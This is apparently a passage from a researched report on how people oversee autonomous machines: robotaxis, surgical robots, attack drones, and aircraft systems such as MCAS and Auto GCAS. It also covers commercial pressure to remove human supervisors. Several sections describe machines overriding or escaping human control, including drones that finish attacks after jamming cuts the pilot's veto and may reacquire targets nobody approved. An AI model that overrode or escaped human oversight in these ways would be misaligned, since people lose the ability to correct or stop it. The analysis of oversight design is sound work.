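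The software had already stopped the car, which was the safe action, and human involvement made the outcome worse. Without an agent, the car might have waited until the bus left, or it might equally have passed the bus by itself, as other Waymo cars had. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December, a month before the agent's mistake, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The NTSB later began looking into another passing, on 25 March, as Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports.

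### Drones that cannot wait

A robotaxi that stops to wait for an answer is usually stable, though it may block an ambulance. A drone in flight has fewer safe ways to wait because it uses up its battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. The limit on the number of drones per person is therefore often how long the most urgent one can wait, which the fan-out formula leaves out.

Suppose one person oversees 20 delivery drones, each of which raises an alarm once an hour on average and needs a minute of attention. The formula would allow 61 drones, but even with 20, in about 27 percent of cases at least one more will raise an alarm before the overseer has finished with the first. If the second drone needs a decision within seven seconds, the limit Faas and colleagues set for people overseeing a single drone, the overseer will usually be too late.

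One person can direct a much larger swarm by deciding less about each machine. In the 2021 closing exercise of OFFSET, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, one operator at a time directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground robots around a mock town. The operator chose tactics, such as surveying a building, and software assigned robots to the task and steered them. The exercise is good evidence that one person can command a swarm, but it doesn't show that the operator could have checked what each robot was about to do.

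The formula also fits swarms poorly because it treats machines as independent. Drones that search a building together have to divide the rooms and stay out of each other's way. If one fails, the operator may need to reassign several others, so a single fault can take much more time to handle than it would in a fleet of separate delivery drones.

When one operator must approve each attack by a group of armed drones, some drones may have to wait. If 50 drones each find a possible target at about the same time, and the operator takes 30 seconds to examine each one, the last drone waits 25 minutes. By then its target may have moved, and the drone may have had to turn back. A commander could send fewer drones, add operators or accept the delay. The remaining options are to approve targets in batches or to approve a class of targets before launch. Both keep a human decision on record, but no human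 examines each target individually.

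## What the machine does when the link fails or the human disagrees

Every remotely supervised robot needs a default action for when no instructions arrive. A drone that has lost its radio link needs one, and so does a drone that waits 25 minutes for its operator's decision, because both are still in the air. The default can be to stop, return to where it started, continue as before or finish the task. Engineers or commanders choose it in advance, so a human has decided what the robot will do, but without seeing the situation it is in.

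### Defaults for a car, an aircraft and a surgical robot

| Machine | Usual default | How the default can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Keeps driving by itself; stops, preferably at the roadside, when it cannot continue | The stopped car blocks a junction or an ambulance, or the car hits something on its way to the roadside |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Flies a preset route home, or circles while it tries to reconnect | The battery runs out, or something stands in the way |
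| Remotely operated surgical robot | Freezes until the link returns or a surgeon in the room takes over | The patient continues to bleed, or moves against the instruments |
| Attack drone with a locked target | Finishes the attack | Nobody can call it off |

Stopping is safe only where a stationary machine does not create a danger. Returning home is not always safe either. Many small drones do this by climbing to a preset height and flying back to their take-off point. That works well over open country, but a drone inspecting the underside of a bridge would climb into the bridge.

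A self-driving car doesn't need a link to steer, so losing one is less urgent. When the car can't continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term is misleading, because a stable stop isn't necessarily the least risky option available.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

That distinction mattered in San Francisco, when a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. The car was empty, and no remote worker was continuously watching it. Koopman reconstructs the sequence from an investigation Cruise commissioned.

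| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto a crossing against the signal; the Cruise car is accelerating towards it at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane for the next one; the car has reached about 13.5 mph and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her in the next lane |
| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; immediate braking would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
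| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; its software registers a side impact |
| 0.2 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

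The car stood still for a twentieth of a second. Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time more than 50 times as long, so even someone already watching the video could not have intervened during the pause. Cruise had connected its staff quickly, but the car by default moved again without waiting for their input.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is reasonable because it clears the lane. Here the software had misclassified the collision, and a mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. A side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car might have kept dragging her for up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel spin, which triggered a check meant for faults in the car's movement.

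Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the Cruise robotaxi should have waited for remote staff before moving, which could have prevented the dragging entirely. The main objection is that waiting cars block streets. Critics had attacked Cruise over stranded robotaxis, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. Some Waymo cars later had the opposite problem when they waited for human confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.

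Always waiting or always clearing the road would therefore do badly in one of these situations. The better default depends on what has just happened, and the Cruise car had enough information to choose it. It had braked because the unidentified object ahead might be a person. Moving after hitting such an object could kill someone, while the risk of waiting is a traffic jam.

Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its in-car safety drivers too early. The operator in Tempe failed to notice a hazard on a quiet road, but an operator in this car would have felt the impact and would probably not have driven on without looking. Remote staff did exercise some authority about eight minutes after the crash, when emergency workers asked them through the car's communication system to keep it still while the workers freed the pedestrian. She survived with severe injuries.

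### Freezing a robot inside a patient

In *telesurgery*, a surgeon at a distant console controls a robot through a network. The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements, so its natural default is to hold still when the commands stop.

*Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* describes an eye surgery robot that stops when the link is too slow or fails. The developers measured the average delay over 20 connections and set the system to suspend the operation if the delay exceeded twice that average. If the link fails entirely, the robot pauses, and either the remote surgeon reconnects or a local surgeon takes over. It resumes only after communication is stable again, because a burst of delayed commands could move a needle inside the eye.

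*Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes six remote liver operations in China, with the surgeon in Wuhan, about 1,200 kilometres from the patients in Guiyang. The link failed during the sixth operation, when an anaesthetist accidentally knocked the network equipment and disconnected it while the surgeon was removing lymph nodes near the liver. The system sounded an alarm. The team in Guiyang withdrew the instruments, watched the abdomen and prepared to take over, while engineers at both ends found the fault over a video call. The engineers restored the link within four minutes, and the patient came to no harm.

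The pause was safe because trained people were standing beside the patient. A freeze alone would not have withdrawn the instruments or dealt with a bleeding vessel. It would also have been riskier while the surgeons were cutting the liver, because they routinely clamped its blood supply then, and a liver can go only so long without blood. The hospital in Guiyang kept a spare console for a local surgeon, so the default response to a lost link was, in effect, to transfer authority to another human.

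In the first of five operations reported in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, the bedside team took over for about the last ten minutes because of a cable fault, and no harm resulted.

Hospitals can also make link failures rarer by adding a backup line. *Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions* describes such a system. During 16 operations, its developers repeatedly cut and restored the main and backup lines, causing 175 switches between them. The surgeons noticed 15 abnormalities, but none coincided with a switch. A backup would not have helped in Guiyang if both lines had run through the equipment that the anaesthetist knocked.

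The best trial of telesurgery, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), provides little evidence about what happens when the link fails. It randomly assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or kidney tumours to remote or local robotic surgery. All 32 remote operations that went ahead succeeded without a switch to the local console. The only failure was in the local group, where equipment crushed a cable before the anaesthetic and delayed the operation by three days. Zero failures in 32 remote operations is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. Some of the authors worked for the robot's maker.

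### How much delay a surgeon can work with

A surgeon can lose control over a slow link before the link fails, because the video shows where the instrument was a moment ago and the error being corrected may already have changed. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this delay in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*. They had 34 medical students, doctors and surgeons use a robot to perform four tasks on a platform that moved from side to side 12 times a minute. Earlier experiments had mostly used still targets, although organs move with breathing and heartbeat. The delay included the time taken by both the network and video processing.

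| Task | No delay | 70 ms | 100 ms | 150 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put forceps into numbered holes | 18.8 s | 23.3 s | 23.9 s | 27.9 s |
| Pass a rope between two hands | 39.6 s | 44.9 s | 47.5 s | 53.8 s |
| Move sticks with one hand | 27.2 s | 32.1 s | 34.1 s | 42.3 s |
| Move rings with two hands | 40.7 s | 47.0 s | 51.2 s | 58.7 s |

With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the tasks took 36 to 56 percent longer than with no delay. Errors such as dropped objects rose steeply between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Nankaku and colleagues concluded that a delay of up to 100 milliseconds may be acceptable, partly because surgeons experienced with robots were about as fast at that delay as beginners were with none. The experienced group had only five participants, and the tasks involved no tissue that could bleed.

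Nankaku and colleagues cite looser limits on delay, of 200, 250, 300 and even 500 milliseconds, from experiments on still targets. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* reports that surgeons hardly notice delays of up to 200 milliseconds, but their performance declines beyond 300. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether clinical claims about such limits are too optimistic. The limits differ partly because the tests differed. A slow robot can still finish a task, so the acceptable delay depends on how much slowness and error the researchers would tolerate.

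Today's dedicated lines can meet the strictest of these limits within one country. In Wang and colleagues' trial, the average round-trip network delay was 20 milliseconds over 1,000 kilometres and 47.5 milliseconds over 2,800 kilometres. Liao and colleagues used the same model of robot and measured another 18 to 30 milliseconds for video processing, which would bring the total for the longer connection to about 66 to 78 milliseconds. The limits are harder to meet between continents. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average delay of 164 milliseconds for operations between Asia and the Middle East, over a round trip of 28,000 kilometres. The local surgeon never had to take over in those operations, so surgery is possible with a delay above 100 milliseconds, though Nankaku and colleagues' results suggest that it would be slower.

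An average also doesn't show how bad the delay was at its worst. During the Chinese liver operation in which the cable came loose, the delay varied by up to 128 milliseconds, while in the other operations it mostly varied by less than 1 millisecond. Surgeons can adapt to a constant lag by moving more slowly, but not to one that changes without warning.

### How a pilot locks a target in Ukraine

Unlike a surgical team, the crew of an attack drone has an enemy trying to break its link. Ukraine uses *terminal guidance*, onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target without the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

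Most of these drones are small quadcopters that a pilot steers using a live video feed. Jammers drown out the radio signal, and portable ones protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, so the link tends to fail as the drone nears the target, when precise steering matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends.

One widely used system, the VGI-9, works as follows:

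1. The pilot enters a PIN before the flight, so that anyone who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions.
2. The pilot flies to the area by video. A display shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. To cross a jammed strip, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
3. The pilot searches for a target, with an enlarged part of the image in a corner of the screen.
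4. After visually confirming the target, the pilot activates the lock.
5. The software flies the drone into the selected point. While the link lasts, the pilot can make small corrections with one control stick, for example towards thinner armour.

Step 5 relies on image tracking. The software stores how the selected part of the picture looks, finds the best match in each new frame and steers so that the match stays in the intended place. It runs on the drone, so jamming the radio doesn't affect it. A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm then tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves.

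The operator has to lock the target before the image is lost. Vladyslav Plaksin, co-owner of the drone maker PG Robotics, told 24 Канал's *Останні 500 метрів війни* ("The last 500 metres of the war") that the whole concept is in jeopardy if the operator cannot lock the target properly or lacks confidence in the image before the handover. An operator whose image is failing has a reason to lock early, on whatever is visible.

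### Eighteen seconds without a veto

A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If the pilot has locked it onto a target and jamming cuts the link at the start of that stretch, the pilot can no longer correct the aim, switch targets or call off the attack.

If the drone locks on to its target at 500 metres and a portable jammer reaches 300 metres, the pilot keeps the link for the first 200 metres after the lock, or about seven seconds. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds on these drones, which leaves the pilot four or five seconds to notice a mistake and send a command. Some systems lock on from much further away. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, which is 36 and 72 seconds of flight at the same speed. Locking on from further away protects the lock from jamming, but it also leaves more time for the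 situation to change before the drone arrives.

In 18 seconds, a person can walk about 25 metres and a lorry at 60 km/h can travel 300 metres. The tracker follows the lorry, even into a street full of people. The tracking that CSIS describes would not detect that the crew had surrendered or that an ambulance had pulled up alongside.

If the target is a parked tank, the drone is fairly comparable to a shell, which gunners cannot recall either and which can be in the air for longer than 18 seconds. The pilot has seen the target, which many gunners never do, and has decided to destroy it. The comparison fails if the target moves, because the drone follows it, while a shell falls where its crew aimed it. A pilot who approved an attack on a lorry did not approve every place the lorry might reach.

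The comparison with a shell is even weaker if smoke or a building hides the target. The software then has to find it again, a step known as reacquisition, and might select a similar vehicle nearby. The machine would then be attacking a vehicle the human had not approved as a target.

### What the hit rates measure

CSIS gives several success rates for these drones.

| Type of mission | Share that succeed |
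|---|---|
| Most missions with small, low-cost drones | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled operators | 30–50% |
| Without autonomous navigation, in CSIS's main comparison | 10–20% |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

CSIS summarizes the main comparison as a three- to fourfold improvement, but that fits only the top of the lower range. An increase from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold. A highly skilled operator would improve by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.7, so much of the benefit seems to come from helping average pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

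The figures came from interviewees in several Ukrainian military organizations and companies, who agreed that they were correct. Some of those companies sell the technology, and CSIS describes no trial comparing similar pilots' attacks on similar targets with and without it. The size of the gain is still plausible, because the software removes two known causes of failure, jamming and unsteady manual flying. It also fits CSIS's report that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

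A "hit" is also loosely defined. Operators expect the drone to strike within a reasonable radius, which will probably reach a tank but not necessarily its weak spot. The rates don't measure whether the pilot identified the target correctly, and better guidance will steer a drone to a misidentified target just as reliably as to a correct one.

### Drones that choose the target

A person still picks the target when a drone uses terminal guidance. In 2025 CSIS found that AI in Ukraine did not usually carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging a target, and that humans still decided whether to attack. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones it began buying that year equal about half a percent of that total.

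Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites experts who told the BBC that Ukraine's Hornet drones can identify and track targets by themselves once launched towards an area. Nick Brown, of the defence intelligence company Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". If no operator confirms those targets, the Hornet fits the US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

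These descriptions come from outside analysts and do not establish whether an operator with a working link confirms each attack. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting and recognizing targets in practically every published long-range strike on Russian logistics. Another expert described an intermediate approach, in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone searches by itself if the link fails. He considered fully autonomous weapons premature because a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or Ukraine's own forces.

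As of late 2026, there is good evidence that drones finish attacks on targets that pilots have locked, and credible but unverified testimony that some also find targets themselves. Software that is allowed to search again for a lost target needs little new equipment to search for one the pilot never saw, so a change of default can lead from the first practice to the second.

### When the human and the machine disagree

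Even when the link works, a person's command can conflict with the software's calculations. Designers have three basic options for deciding which prevails, and a single machine can combine them.

| Design | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The human always wins | A stop button on a surgical robot | The machine carries out human mistakes |
| The machine limits the human | A robot arm that keeps a surgeon's saw inside a boundary | The limit may be wrong for this patient |
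| The machine overrides the human | Automatic ground collision avoidance in a fighter jet | A false reading can defeat a correct decision |

Waymo's cars also put software above a human command, since they can reject a path suggested by a remote agent. This is easier to justify than overriding someone on the spot, because the remote agent knows less about the traffic than the car does.

### Limits and stop controls in surgery

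A surgeon's command to stop usually overrides a surgical robot's software. The override button on a bone-milling robot, for example, halts the cutter whatever the software calculates. Stopping is the easiest command to prioritize because a mistaken stop usually does less damage than a mistaken cut.

Commands to move are different. The eye-surgery robot treats a movement far outside its preset limits as overspeed, stops, and requires the user to confirm before it continues. This protects the patient from corrupted signals and slips of the hand. The surgeon still has final authority, but confirming the movement adds a short delay.

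The Mako knee robot uses a boundary instead. The surgeon moves the saw, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. A force limit similarly stops the robot from pressing harder than a set value. Both rely on earlier measurements, such as those from a scan or a typical patient. If the registration is off by a few millimetres, the boundary protects the wrong piece of bone. A surgeon who sees the error has to change or switch off the boundary before cutting in the right place.

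### MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows how an override can go wrong. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed its handling at steep nose-up angles. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large surface on the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

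On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air flight 610 as it climbed normally out of Jakarta. MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts of up to about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back hard on the column stopped automatic nose-down movements of the stabilizer. Boeing designed MCAS to disable that protection when active, and the pilots' manual did not describe the system.

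Pilots could permanently override MCAS with a pair of switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. A crew on the same aircraft had used them the day before the crash, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) drew pilots' attention to the procedure. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

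The Lion Air crew did not know what was moving the stabilizer, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The Ethiopian crew knew more but lost causal power because the forces on the tail became too great for them to turn the manual wheel. An off switch preserves final authority only if the person can still fly the aircraft after using it.

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with a revised MCAS. The new version compares readings from two sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

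### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, also takes the controls from a pilot, but has a far better record. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot.

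In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for him to recover but could not control the student's aircraft. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots.

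The Air Force's count is persuasive because each case has a flight recording of the aircraft heading for the ground and then recovering. It excludes crashes the system could not prevent, such as those caused by engine failure, and in some cases the pilot might have recovered without the system.

Auto GCAS works better than MCAS partly because no conscious pilot wants to fly into a mountain, so its override rarely conflicts with a pilot's decision. Its designers also ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can cancel the recovery. Intervening earlier would be safer in theory, but it would interrupt deliberate low flying and give pilots a reason to switch the system off.

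This approach is difficult to transfer to the other machines. Terrain is fixed and mapped, but surgical instruments work among tissue that moves and bleeds, and they have to cut some of it. Cars have a clearer equivalent in automatic emergency braking, though the system must distinguish obstacles from everything else its sensors detect. For an attack drone, the nearest equivalent would be software that breaks off the attack when the tracker loses its target or detects a person it should not hit. This would substitute for the pilot's veto when jamming cuts the link, but it would cause some attacks on legitimate targets to fail, and the software would have to reliably recognize the people it is meant to spare.

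## Commercial pressure to remove the human

Automatic ground collision avoidance takes control from a pilot for a few seconds and then returns it. Robotaxi companies have a financial reason to take control permanently, because a person who supervises one car costs about as much per hour as a person who drives it.

### What a person in every car would cost

Suppose a company runs 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's fleet in February 2026, around the clock and pays $25 an hour for a supervisor's time.

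| Cars per supervisor | Cost per vehicle-hour | Cost per year for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $657 million |
| 2 | $12.50 | $329 million |
| 10 | $2.50 | $66 million |
| 43 (Waymo's ratio) | $0.58 | $15 million |
| 86 | $0.29 | $8 million |

Most of the saving comes from the first few cars added to each supervisor's workload. Giving each supervisor a second car saves $12.50 per vehicle-hour, while going from 43 cars to 86 saves 29 cents. Companies can therefore save a lot on wages by taking the attendant out of the car, but little more by keeping the remote team small. At $25 an hour, Waymo could double the number of agents on duty for about $15 million a year, so cost alone is a weak justification for long queues in an emergency.

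Waymo does not publish what it pays its agents, and those in the Philippines probably earn less. Researchers disagree about how much automation would save in total. *Cost-based Analysis of Autonomous Mobility Services* (Bösch, Becker and colleagues, 2018) estimated that it would cut the cost of a Swiss city taxi from 2.73 to 0.41 francs per passenger-kilometre, mostly by eliminating the driver's pay. *Autonomous taxis & public health* (Nunes and Hernandez, 2020) put the cost of a driverless taxi in San Francisco at $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, allowing for human oversight and time without passengers, compared with $0.72 for a privately owned car. Both estimates predate large driverless services, but the gap between them shows how much depends on costs other than the driver.

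Competition also pushes companies to remove the driver. In its 2019 prospectus, Uber warned investors that its finances could suffer if competitors commercialized autonomous vehicles first. Once one company can run taxis cheaply without drivers, a competitor that still uses drivers has to charge more or accept a lower profit.

### Tesla's robotaxis, city by city

Tesla removed its onboard staff in stages. Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* covers the first stages, and Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) covers the later ones.

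| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Rides begin in Austin with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
| December 2025 | Tesla tests cars in Austin without the monitor |
| January 2026 | A few cars in Austin carry paying passengers without a monitor |
| April 2026 | Model Y cars operate without monitors in Dallas |
| September 2026 | The Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, opens to the public in Austin |
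| November 2026 | The Cybercab reaches Dallas |

In January, observers saw chase cars following the robotaxis that had no monitor on board. A chase car with a driver costs at least as much as a monitor in the passenger seat, so Tesla probably saved no money on those trips at first. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous by August.

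By November Tesla also served Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. In *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Kothari attributes the concentration in Texas and Florida to their lighter regulation. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have drivers because California's rules require them. So whether a car has a driver depends partly on state law, as well as on what the software can do.

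Tesla reported that its Robotaxi fleet had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. It reported 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October. On 2 December it claimed more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not say whether this included supervised driving. If all those miles were unsupervised, the fleet averaged about a million miles a week after mid-October, nearly three times its average over the previous six weeks. Fleet growth could explain the increase, but so could a change in what Tesla counts.

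### Crash reports and investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies that operate automated vehicles. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited, counts 43 reports for Tesla's robotaxi service, up from 22 in July. The median speed before impact was 1 mph, and no crashes happened on a highway.

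The human's role affects how Cybercab crashes are recorded. Of eight reported crashes, four involved the robotaxi service in Austin, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, and NHTSA files those with crashes of ordinary driver assistance. The test-car crashes included a collision at 53 mph and caused two minor injuries. In its October safety report, Tesla claimed no injuries in its 3.11 million driverless miles, a figure that excludes these test cars and all miles driven with a monitor on board. Tesla also withheld its descriptions of the four test-car crashes as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drivers tried to intervene.

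On 4 September, the day after the Cybercab launch, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 1,000 of the cars. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* explains that US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and that NHTSA wants to know why Tesla concluded that certain safety standards did not apply to a car without manual controls. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles a year. Tesla had not applied, and its head of engineering said the limit would not affect the Cybercab. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* reports that NHTSA began a second review in October, after a petition alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in school zones.

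Removing the human is hard to reverse in the production Cybercab because it lacks driving controls. Tesla can put a monitor back in a Model Y within a day, and that person can reach the steering wheel, but someone in a Cybercab could at most request a stop. Tesla has also invited some customers to buy a Cybercab, which they will have no way to drive, for $29,990 plus a compulsory $299 monthly subscription.

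### Waymo's longer route

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, took much longer. It tested cars with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017, but when it started a paid service there in December 2018, the cars carried safety drivers. It opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. In San Francisco it again started with safety drivers, then carried its own employees without drivers, and later the public.

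Tesla went from its first monitored rides to its first unmonitored ones in seven months. Comparing that pace with Waymo's is a little unfair to Tesla, which had already gathered years of data from customers who supervised its software in their own cars. Waymo's slower approach also did not prevent its later trouble with school buses and dark traffic lights. But Tesla's customers were not trained test drivers, and a record of supervised driving cannot fully show how the software would have performed unsupervised.

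Companies do not always remove the driver as soon as the law allows. Britain opened a permit route for driverless taxis in May 2026, but London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber with the software company Wayve, did not use it. The cars have ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The companies give up the saving on wages for now, but they can carry passengers while the software accumulates driving time in London.

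### The case for removing the human

Companies that build driverless cars are selling the absence of a driver. A blind passenger can travel alone, a parent can work on the way home, and a cheaper taxi can serve people who could not afford one with a driver. None of these benefits is available if someone has to watch the road.

The companies also argue that human intervention will eventually make cars less safe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, comparing cars to elevators in April 2019. Elevators once had operators who moved them between floors with a lever, he said, and now nobody would want a stranger to work the lever. Musk accepted that monitoring makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a person, but argued that once the system is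 dramatically better, monitoring adds little and intervention does harm.

The conditional argument is sound, because a supervisor who overrules a very reliable machine will mostly be wrong, as the arithmetic of good reviewers showed. But unlike a car, an elevator moves along a fixed shaft that nobody else uses, and if it fails, it can stop without blocking an ambulance. The argument also depends on knowing when a machine has become reliable enough. Musk said he would be "shocked" if it took longer than the following year. Tesla first carried paying passengers without a monitor almost seven years later, and then only in a few cars.

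### How closely a car checks its driver

The owner of a car with driver assistance supervises it without pay, so the manufacturer saves no wages by removing the human supervisor. Its incentive is instead that drivers pay for relief from the work of driving, and every alert telling them to watch the road takes away some of that relief.

Regulators have pushed for stricter checks. NHTSA investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, and found a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority". The car did much of the driving but did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars for a software update that added more prominent alerts and could suspend inattentive drivers from using automatic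 steering. The update still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, citing 20 crashes since then.

Tesla meanwhile loosened the checks on driver attention in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In 2024 it began to rely mainly on a camera that watches the driver's face, so attentive drivers no longer had to keep tugging the steering wheel. This was reasonable because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. Musk's statement in December 2025 that the software would let drivers text, depending on traffic, is harder to defend. A driver reading a message cannot supervise the car, and most US states ban texting at the wheel.

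Lives can depend on that supervision. In June 2026, a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, and NHTSA opened a special investigation, according to Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

In November 2026, Tesla gave Full Self-Driving (FSD) a more modest name in Europe, Tesla Assisted Driving. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links the change to the company's efforts to win approval under a revised United Nations regulation on driver assistance. The new name describes the driver's role more accurately, but it does not by itself make drivers more attentive.

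### The moral crumple zone

A manufacturer can keep a human in the seat to take the blame rather than to improve safety. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be held morally and legally responsible despite having had only limited control over the system, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

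Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design that had confused them. The prosecution of Uber's safety operator after the Tempe crash follows the same pattern, though she had also broken a clear rule. An operator who is at fault is still a moral crumple zone if the blame they receive exceeds the control they had.

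If courts blame the driver for every crash, manufacturers have a perverse incentive to give the software as much of the driving as possible while keeping a human legally responsible for it. The driver's authority can then shrink without any change in the driver's liability.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami considered the limits of that protection. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

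According to the pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian. It did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the collision and displayed a visual alert, which the driver could not see because he was looking at the floor.

Tesla had strong evidence against McGee. He accepted that watching the road was his job, that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He had also overridden the speed limit. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that his phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot, and one of them had no empirical data to support her opinion that the name confused drivers.

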